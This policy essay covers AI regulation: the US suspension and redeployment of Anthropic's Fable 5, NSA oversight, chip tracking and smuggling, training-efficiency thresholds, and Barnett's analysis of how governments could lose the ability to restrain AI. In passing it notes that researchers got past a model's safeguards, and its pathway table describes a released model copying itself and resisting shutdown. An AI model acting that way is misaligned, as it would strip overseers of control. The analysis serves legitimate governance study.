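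The accord has moved quickly, however. In early December the six companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If they meet those deadlines, auditors will be at work at least a year before Illinois requires them.

But each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. Stan adds that audits have no deadline. A company that disliked an audit's early findings could let the work drag on for years without breaking its commitment. The accord is good evidence that developers will accept light duties they helped to write, but little evidence of what they would do if an auditor told them to delay a valuable model.

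### Orders and requests from the executive branch

The US government has had more effect on developers through direct pressure. In May 2026 Trump rejected a draft executive order that would have required a 90-day review of new models before release, over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web. He signed a much weaker order on 2 June.

The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before any other partner gets them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

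Ten days later, on 12 June, the government stopped a release anyway. Anthropic had launched two versions of a new model on 9 June: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a few trusted organisations. The government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

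Officials were worried about a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested the method and found that several weaker models, including one from a competitor, could find the same flaws. Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reason for it.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

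This burdened Anthropic far more than SB 53 does. Anthropic lost the use of its best product for 18 days, starting three days after launch. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government used export-control powers, which Congress gave the executive branch long before anyone built a frontier model, to make Anthropic withdraw Fable. Officials had reportedly asked Anthropic to withdraw it voluntarily, but Amodei resisted (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A legal order then got it withdrawn within hours. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, describes developers giving way to officials who have "no actual authorities or laws" behind them, which is right about AI laws but not about export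 controls.

Once a government has used a power like this, its requests carry more weight, because companies have seen what could happen to them. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process wasn't "optimal", but went along with it. Lawyers writing for Mondaq had warned that the voluntary review might become close to mandatory in practice.

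The NSA appears to play a large part in regulating AI companies. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Other federal agencies lack the technical staff to do this work.

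A dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers private, shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such a regime. In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The companies had told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption.

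VandeHei could not establish whether every company paused. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement that announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to their findings. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

So the episode is poor evidence that the NSA can stop a line of research, but better evidence that the government can learn of dangerous discoveries early. If VandeHei's account is right, the companies told the government about one months before the public heard of it. Current transparency laws might not have produced that warning, because the discovery had not yet harmed anyone.

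### Why this kind of control is less durable

Pressure from officials can end when they leave office. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report on their largest training runs, and Trump rescinded the order after returning to office. By contrast, a future governor who disliked SB 53 would have to persuade the legislature to repeal it. Statutes can be weakened too, as the European delay shows, but that usually takes a public vote that opponents can anticipate.

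Secrecy makes informal control even more fragile. If the NSA stops a model for a bad reason, or approves one it should have stopped, few people can object. Leicht reports that the administration declined to publish its framework for access to frontier models. A new administration could abandon such a framework without anyone outside noticing.

Sudden orders are also hard for developers to plan around. The June order to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute. Anthropic's support for a statute is partly self-interest, since any company in its position would prefer clear rules to sudden orders, but that support could still help get one passed.

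Some people who distrust government control reach a similar conclusion. The post *A simple model of AI governance* on the blog Marginal Revolution predicts that a federal government with no say over AI "will lunge and take over the whole thing", and recommends giving it a limited, useful way to interfere. Leicht wants Congress to pass at least a minimal law soon, because officials might then hesitate before acting alone. Leicht also warns that legislators who wait for a crisis tend to hand even more power to the executive, as they did with the Patriot Act after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

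### Whether the companies have outgrown their regulators

Frontier developers have become much more powerful since California's first attempt to regulate them. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $18 billion in 2024 and at $965 billion in May 2026. Fortune reported that by 4 December its shares were about 45% above their IPO price of two weeks earlier, which implies that the company was worth a little over $2 trillion.

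Governments also now need these companies' products. Early in 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic make Claude available for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a "supply-chain risk", but by April the NSA, which is part of the department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

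FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that the dispute continued in September, when Anthropic was adding a newer model to its service for government customers. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic but could not make it accept the terms. Just Security concludes that a government that refuses to regulate the leading developers "remains at their mercy".

Governments have not failed more often as AI companies have grown, which suggests that the companies' power has not yet reduced what governments can do. In 2024, when Anthropic was worth about a hundredth of what it is now, California's governor blocked a strong rule. In June 2026, when Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion, the federal government shut down the company's best product in a day. The three state laws also date from the period of fastest growth.

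The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence on the other side, but it is a special case because the Pentagon wanted a company to remove limits on its product and planned to keep using the product afterwards. A government that wants a model switched off doesn't need to keep using it. Dependence on a model therefore weakens a government more as a customer than as a regulator, at least until officials rely on the model too heavily to switch it off. The NSA's use of Mythos suggests that this may not be far away.

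The companies' growth has probably had more effect on what governments want to do. Trump turned down the 90-day review for fear of losing a lead over other countries. Spending on data centres has sped up economic growth and raised share prices, so a politician who slowed the industry would risk upsetting people with retirement accounts. Leicht describes the government and the developers as co-dependent, because the government needs the developers for strategic advantage and the stock market, and the developers need the government's goodwill.

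Going public could make Anthropic easier or harder to regulate. Bove suggested in July that the company had reason to please the administration because a feud might spoil its share sale. The sale is over, but another suspension would now hurt the share price immediately. The company therefore has more to fear from an order like the one in June, but officials also have more reason not to issue one, because many voters now own the shares.

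### Hard to regulate, or hardly tried?

The record is short and can be read in two ways. AI companies may be so hard to regulate that years of effort have produced only paperwork and small fines. Or few governments may have seriously tried, and those that did may have got roughly what they asked for.

The second reading fits modest rules better. California, New York and Illinois all adopted such rules between September 2025 and July 2026, against companies with enormous resources. Some of the groups behind SB 53, such as Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, were tiny by comparison. But these states are friendlier to regulation than most, and their legislators had already removed the parts that companies disliked most. Campaigners probably wouldn't have the same success in every state or with a tougher bill.

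The feasibility of strong rules is harder to judge because there have been so few attempts to pass them. SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and the draft order for a 90-day review each lacked only one signature. That could mean strong rules are feasible, but two Democratic governors and a Republican president all declined to sign. Politicians this different probably had a shared reason, such as fear of driving away a valuable industry.

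Governments can suppress an industry when they want to. In 2021, China banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, and a huge business collapsed within months, even though parents were competing fiercely to get their children ahead. This shows that a race between rivals does not make regulation impossible. But the Chinese government did not have to face an election or an independent court, and armies do not depend on private tutoring, so the example is less useful for predicting what a democracy would do about an industry it considers vital to its defence.

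The two readings also overlap, because governments may not try when they expect to fail. The political scientist Matthew Crenson studied this in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). East Chicago, Indiana, passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but neighbouring Gary, where one steel company dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power was enough to keep air pollution off the agenda, with hardly any lobbying. Some AI bills may never have been introduced for the same reason.

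Even so, the difficulty so far has mostly been in getting rules enacted. When the US government gave a frontier developer a legal order, the developer obeyed it the same day, while insisting that the order was wrong. Showing that AI companies are beyond control would require a government to adopt a strong rule, try to enforce it and find that a developer could ignore it. That has not yet happened with a frontier developer.

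## How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

The US government's June 2026 order worked because Anthropic had kept the only copies of its models and could switch them off. If thousands of people had already downloaded the models, the same order would have achieved very little.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether major governments could still restrain AI if they came to see it as too dangerous, and how they could lose that ability. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, but the paper doesn't address whether they should do so now. Barnett thinks governments have a chance to keep the option of restraining AI if they act soon.

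### What governments would need to be able to do

The system of restraint Barnett has in mind comes from a treaty that MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its central rule is a training compute threshold, a limit on how many computing operations a developer may use to train a model. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

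The ban would start at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. It would prohibit new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train, but people could keep using existing ones.

Governments can't enforce a limit on operations unless they know where the chips are. Countries would therefore have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, into monitored data centres. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) They would track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites. Inspectors, or devices on the chips, would check that owners were running existing models and not training new ones. Governments would also restrict some research, because better methods let a developer train a more capable model within the limit. Each country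 would have to let its rivals verify that it was following these rules.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty. Barnett argues that the monitoring matters anyway, because a government that only wanted to slow AI down or require certain safety methods would also need most of it. Regulations that rely on lawsuits or company reports need much less monitoring. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are mostly of that kind, so governments could still enforce them after losing everything Barnett describes.

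### Why training is easier to restrict than use

A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone who has the finished model can run it on a few. A government therefore has to watch only a limited number of very large buildings to restrict training, but it might have to watch every office with a rack of servers to restrict use.

The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are also easy to copy. The largest open models' weights take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so even the small clusters that the treaty leaves alone could probably run such a model.

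Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because even a developer that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it. Training leaves copies on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so once one country had trained a dangerous model, its rivals would have to assume that it still had a copy.

### The fifteen pathways

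Barnett describes fifteen "pathways" by which governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Pathway | What would happen | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing chips | Smuggling, stockpiling or secrecy hides too many chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | New chips | Production spreads to more factories and countries | Difficult |
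| Hardware | Cheating on monitoring | Owners disguise what their chips are doing | Reversible |
| Threshold erosion | Distributed training | Many small clusters train one model together | Difficult |
| Threshold erosion | Algorithmic progress | The same abilities take fewer operations | Almost impossible |
| Threshold erosion | New paradigms and inference scaling | Abilities come from new methods, or from running a model for longer | Almost impossible |
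| Threshold erosion | Failed research limits | Researchers keep finding ways under the threshold | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Development | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Release | Outsiders publish, steal or download its weights | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Autonomous models | A released model copies itself and resists shutdown | Almost impossible |
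| Political feasibility | Dependence and public support | People and businesses can't or won't do without further progress | Difficult |
| Political feasibility | Company influence | AI companies lobby successfully against restraint | Reversible |
| Political feasibility | Refusal of verification | Major powers won't admit inspectors | Reversible |
| Political feasibility | Weak deterrence | Countries don't expect punishment for cheating | Reversible |
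| Political feasibility | Geopolitical change | War or new rivalries make a US–China deal harder | Difficult |

The number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the total, because a government that had tracked 97% of the world's chips might still have missed enough for a large training run. Governments could add to the problem by stockpiling chips before a ban or keeping inspectors out of military data centres. Barnett worries less about new ways of making chips, because these have taken decades to mature.

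If countries stopped trusting the monitoring devices, they could unplug their chips and let rival inspectors confirm the chips were off. Everyone would lose the use of existing AI, but governments could still restrain AI. That fallback may be why Barnett rates cheating on monitoring as reversible.

Distributed training would allow a developer to avoid large data centres by linking many small clusters over the internet. Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But a skilled developer might hide the traffic, and a lower memory cap would require governments to inspect many more sites.

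Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could substantially help someone develop a system that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. The most extreme case is a model that spreads without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report on possible responses, such as setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere or shutting down the global internet. Even those might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

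Political pressure could also keep governments from using the tools they have to restrain AI. Investors have put huge sums into data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and many people may come to rely on it. Job losses or misuse could instead lead the public to support restrictions. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, so a refusal today need not be permanent.

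One pathway can also lead to another. On Barnett's map of their connections, eight of the other fourteen pathways could directly cause someone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model. Two of those eight, cheating on monitoring and refusing inspections, are easily reversible themselves but might lead to a result that governments could not reverse.

### What a reversible rating says about companies

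Barnett's rating for company influence is reasonable if it covers only the influence itself. Voters can turn against an industry, and a legislature can pass a bill it rejected the year before. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

If "harder" means harder to recover from, companies look easier to deal with than dangerous AI, because campaigners who lose to a lobby can try again. A foundation that considered only this might leave companies until last and spend its money on the five pathways that are almost impossible to reverse.

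But companies do much to cause those five. They find more efficient training methods, build the models and decide whether to publish the weights. Barnett's map links company influence only to public dependence on AI and to countries' refusal of inspections, which seems to understate the companies' role.

If companies used their influence to delay a chip-tracking law by two years, much of the damage would be permanent, even if they later lost that influence. Congress could then pass the law, but the chips sold during the delay would already be scattered around the world. If training had become ten times more efficient each year, 1,000 hidden chips could do what would once have taken 100,000.

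The foundation can use this to compare defeats. If a bill on how chatbots may advertise and a bill on chip tracking both failed now and passed a few years later, the first delay would mean a few years of bad advertising, while the second could leave governments unable to track chips at all.

The rating could also become outdated. Barnett expects AI companies to use their systems to persuade the public, and cites a report that one company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked the company's critics. A company with an obedient superintelligence might have influence that nobody could reverse.

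### How quickly a threshold wears out

A rule that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 ÷ g^t operations after t years. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 for g.

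| Improvement per year | Operations needed after three years | Time until the run falls below 10^24 | Time 16 H100s would take after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years | 15 years |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 2 years | 5 months |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10^22 | 1.7 years | 5 weeks |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 years | 16 hours |

The last column is based on an assumed speed of 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each H100, and it doesn't account for the chips' memory limits. The same 16 chips would need almost 400 years to do the run with today's methods.

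At the slow end of the range, the treaty would still ban the training run in three years. At the fast end, the run would need far fewer than the 10^22 operations at which monitoring starts, and someone with $500,000 worth of chips could finish it in a day.

Nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a catastrophically dangerous model. But even if it takes ten times as much as a government assumed, the government gains only about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast one.

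The figure of 3 comes from research on pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, between 2012 and 2023. The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, the post fitted a line through the models that had reached it with record-low computing. Averaging the slopes with subjective weights gave 60, while the median slope was 16. The post's forecast for the next year was about 20, a third of Barnett's upper figure, with an 80% chance of falling between 2 and 200.

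Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It attributes the poor quality of the estimates to developers often not publishing how much computing they used, and to benchmarks becoming too easy before anyone can follow a long trend.

Some experiments suggest that small, hidden clusters would benefit less than these figures imply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, these innovations and others taken from other research accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest appeared only as training runs grew, so somebody with 16 chips would get little benefit from it.

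A separate analysis, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimated that algorithms became only about 1.6 times as efficient each year when data and model size stayed the same. At that rate, the run would still take 2.4 × 10^25 operations after three years.

In practice, though, training data keeps improving, and some of it comes from other AI models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original model's abilities while using 3% of the computing. A hidden developer could copy a strong model's abilities this way without repeating the original training run. Every strong model that people can download or query may therefore help weaken the threshold.

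The evidence is too weak to support any one rate, but most of it suggests that a threshold would last a few years, not decades. The treaty's limits on research are therefore important, because without them governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and would eventually be inspecting home computers.

### Where the chips are

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

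Chip production is concentrated too. TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

A government that watched only frontier developers would miss most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that these companies probably use less than half of all AI compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. It would be better to start by watching the cloud companies that own the chips.

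Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The middle estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but roughly a third of China's. That would be enough for six training runs of 100,000 chips each if the chips were in one place, or about 41,000 clusters of 16 if they were divided up.

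Inspections do not always catch chip smugglers. On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to a case over the alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips in servers made by Super Micro Computer. They allege that the smugglers showed US inspectors replica servers after the real ones had gone to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The case has not yet gone to trial.

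Legal sales could spread even more chips than smuggling. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. No estimate of smuggled chips comes close to three million. The US government had cleared H200 sales to ten Chinese companies by May. A government that wanted to keep track of exported chips could begin by attaching conditions to the sales it approves.

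### Whether tracking can catch up

One way to track a chip is to send it a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after a 10-millisecond round trip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. The owner can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than this limit, so cannot easily make a distant chip look close. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated this on H100s.

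The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Foster's account is right, company influence is at least part of the obstacle to chip tracking.

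The Chip Security Act is also weaker than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department settle for periodic inspections. An owner who knew when inspectors were coming could move the evidence. The department would also have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

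The bill would cover only the minority of chips that are outside the United States. This makes sense for a law against smuggling. But under Barnett's system, China would need proof that American companies were not secretly training a banned model, and the bill would not provide it.

Large sites are already hard to hide. Epoch AI used satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. If a nonprofit can do this, an intelligence agency can presumably do better. A cluster of 16 chips would not show up in satellite images, which is another reason to restrain training before a finished model exists.

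### Whether dangerous models already exist

Barnett's system would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. That assumption may not hold, because Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any that substantially helps to develop dangerous ones.

Anthropic's latest models may be close to that line. METR (2026) cites self-reported estimates that AI makes researchers between about two and four times as productive, though the sources of both estimates urge caution. METR had also thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed the company's own warning threshold. Barnett does not say how much help counts as substantial, so careful officials could disagree about whether such a model already exists.

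Even if Anthropic has lost control of the model, governments would not have, because the company does not publish the model's weights. An open-weight model of similar ability is the greater danger, because no company could withdraw it once people had downloaded it.

The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and trail the leading American ones by months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the US government ordered a company to keep a model private, something similar might therefore become available to everyone in less than a year. The Chinese government could, however, forbid its developers to publish weights if it came to share these worries.

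### How far to trust the argument

Barnett works at MIRI, whose *Summary* (2026) describes its preferred path, in which humanity builds an "off switch" for AI development and then probably uses it. A researcher who wants a halt has some reason to say that the chance for one is slipping away. But much of the evidence on chips and training efficiency comes from people outside MIRI. That evidence supports the concern about smuggling better than the claim that training efficiency improves 60-fold each year.

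The ratings are judgements, without probabilities or a scoring rule behind them. "Almost impossible" covers both a dangerous model that one company keeps on guarded servers and one that is copying itself across the internet, though a government could do far more about the first. Algorithmic progress is irreversible because researchers can't unlearn a method, but governments might still slow the next discovery, and a company can keep a method secret for a while.

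Legal thresholds based on training compute could also overlook models that gain their abilities by reasoning for longer when people use them, as Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. At the time, larger pre-training runs seemed to be producing smaller gains, which is no longer the case. The warning still applies because developers now improve their models in several ways at once, and a rule that counts operations has to specify which ones to include.

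Some of the trends could turn in governments' favour. Tracking and monitoring technology is improving, and political will may grow as the dangers become clearer. Barnett responds that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should act before they are sure. This argument is persuasive for measures that cost little but much less so for expensive ones, because the same uncertainty means the point could be many years away.

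*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours building the ability to restrain AI, but warns that doing so could concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian governments or provoke a backlash. Barnett's proposals show how power might become more concentrated. To keep chips easy to track, governments would limit how many small buyers can purchase directly and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies instead. Five companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, and this would make them richer and harder to do without.

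Barnett's other proposals are less awkward. Governments would locate existing chips, keep chipmaking equipment away from countries unlikely to accept inspections, fund research on monitoring and begin exchanging information with rivals. They would also require developers to report their models' abilities, safety incidents and chip stocks, and would protect whistleblowers. SB 53 already covers incidents and whistleblowers, but it doesn't cover the suppliers of computing power, who know where many of the chips are.

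## The case for waiting and the case for preparing

Peter Barnett wants governments to act before they are sure that AI is dangerous. Safety rules have seldom come about that way. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but Congress did not regulate civil aviation until 1926, after there had been many crashes to learn from. The economist John Cochrane thinks AI regulation should follow the same order. "Most regulation takes place as we gain experience with a technology," he wrote in an essay quoted by the Hoover Institution, where he works.

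### What people might learn by waiting

Reason's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints the end of that essay, in which Cochrane answers the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu had warned that new technology can disrupt society in ways nobody foresees, and he wanted more democratic say over it. Cochrane agrees that nobody can foresee the effects, but he argues that this includes regulators, so he would let companies compete and leave courts, journalists and universities to help deal with problems as they appear.

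Cochrane was blunter on a 2026 Cato Institute podcast, *AI Must We Act Now*. He was discussing a letter in which hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures urged policymakers to act now. He said that anyone proposing a rule should first identify a market failure, meaning a reason why buyers and sellers would do badly if left alone. He also fears that if companies needed approval before releasing a model, firms that had spent $100 billion on one would welcome the rule for keeping cheaper rivals out. He thinks officials might also use the power to censor, and guesses that they would start by asking the chatbot who won the 2020 election.

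The fear of censorship is a good reason to keep officials from regulating a chatbot's opinions, but a weaker reason to oppose testing whether a model can help design a weapon. There is also a fairly clear market failure, because a catastrophe would hurt people who never bought the product, and a company worth $2 trillion that caused $20 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it. Cochrane's historical examples are mostly about workers replaced by machines, such as weavers and farm workers. Those losses built up over years, and a government could compensate people afterwards.

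Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is a more surprising advocate of patience because he expects superintelligence. In September 2025 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there was an 80–90% chance of it within 20 years. He takes AI-assisted bioweapons seriously and worries about AI companies worth $50 trillion. But he thinks that "regulation invites path dependency" and that a law aimed at the wrong danger could help bring about a worse one.

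Ball's example is open models, whose weights anyone can download. If the main danger is that a few companies become too powerful, spreading capable models widely might be part of the remedy. But a legislature worried about rogue AI might already have banned them. Ball admits that open models could also be a terrible idea. Since he doesn't know which is true, he would take small steps now and put off the large ones.

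Ball opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and supported SB 53 a year later, partly because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had impressed him. So a sceptic can change his mind quickly when the evidence changes. But SB 53 was also a much lighter bill, so it is hard to say how much the evidence alone would have changed his view.

In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht argues that lawmakers keep regulating last year's technology. The drafters of the EU's AI Act began with particular uses of AI, then added a section on general-purpose models when those took off, with thresholds based on training compute. Developers then began to get large gains by letting models reason for longer, and training compute doesn't capture those gains.

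SB 1047, which relied partly on a $100 million cost threshold, would have become outdated just as quickly. Winter and Bullock point out that within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind DeepSeek-R1, one of the best reasoning models at the time. The bill would still have covered the largest American developers, but not DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download.

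Since Leicht wrote, larger training runs have begun to yield gains again, so a legislator who had dropped compute thresholds in 2025 would have made the opposite mistake. This supports Leicht's view that nobody can predict which methods will matter. It also weakens the case for waiting, because the technology may never settle.

Leicht recognizes this difficulty. How companies allocate their computer chips reveals little, because the same chips can do many kinds of work. Data on jobs and economic growth are more reliable but could arrive after the dangerous moment. Leicht concludes that nobody knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively, but supports transparency rules and a more capable government, and opposes a ban on state AI laws.

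The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there will be much more time. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes inventing an AI method from building useful products with it and from getting people to change how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

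If AI follows the same path, regulators will have decades to watch and adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that early rules lock in categories that later stop making sense. If a law labels all uses of AI in insurance "high-risk", for instance, an insurer might face the same paperwork for software that reads scanned forms as for software that rejects claims.

Their account of adoption is convincing for hospitals and law firms but much less so for AI research, because a developer that uses its own model to build the next one doesn't have to persuade customers to adopt it. Some capabilities also matter before many people have them. Winter and Bullock mention that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated bug-finding to help defenders more than attackers, and they may be right, but governments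 did not get decades to prepare for it.

### Three regulatory mistakes

Opponents of early rules often cite laws that went wrong. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a clear case of a legislature guessing badly about technology. Record companies feared digital tape because each copy would be as good as the original. Congress required digital recorders to allow copies of an original but block copies of those copies, and it put a levy on recorders and blank tapes. The Act left out general-purpose computers, which people were using to copy music by the end of the decade. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover one of the first portable MP3 players.

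Congress correctly predicted that digital copying would hurt the record companies, but not which machine people would use. The mistake did little harm, since buyers paid only a small levy and Congress could still pass another law. It did so in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which made it illegal to break a digital lock even when the copying itself was lawful. Security researchers have long complained that this deters them from studying flaws in software. The 1998 law was arguably more harmful than the 1992 one, even though Congress knew far more about the internet by then.

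The US limits on exporting encryption did more damage. In the 1990s the government capped the encryption in exported software at 40-bit keys, according to Freethink's *Governing AGI*. Officials had not expected software companies to resist maintaining separate versions for Americans and foreigners, so the weaker encryption became the default everywhere, including in the United States. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1997 a graduate student using about 250 computers found such a key in three and a half hours.

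The government dropped most of the limits in 2000. But in 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using it.

This is good evidence for Ball's worry about path dependence, but weak evidence for waiting. Governments had treated encryption as a military technology for decades and knew what it could do. They misjudged how companies would respond, and could just as easily have made that mistake ten years later. The case is a reason to be wary of rules that require companies to build something specific into their products, because those rules leave much more behind after a legislature repeals them than a duty to report incidents does.

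Nuclear power is the example with the highest stakes. Cochrane says vague fears shut it off for a generation and left the world with expensive electricity and a climate problem. Winter and Bullock sympathize with this complaint and think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power could have prevented.

But regulators did much of the damage to nuclear power years after the industry began. The United States opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, under an agency whose job included promoting it. Many of the costly requirements came in the 1970s and after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the American industry. Germany sped up the closure of its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last of them in 2023. Anyone who fears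 a similar outcome for AI therefore has a reason to want a competent regulator before the first serious accident.

Winter and Bullock add that the science behind nuclear power also produced nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy. An advocate of waiting has to believe that AI will be more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons.

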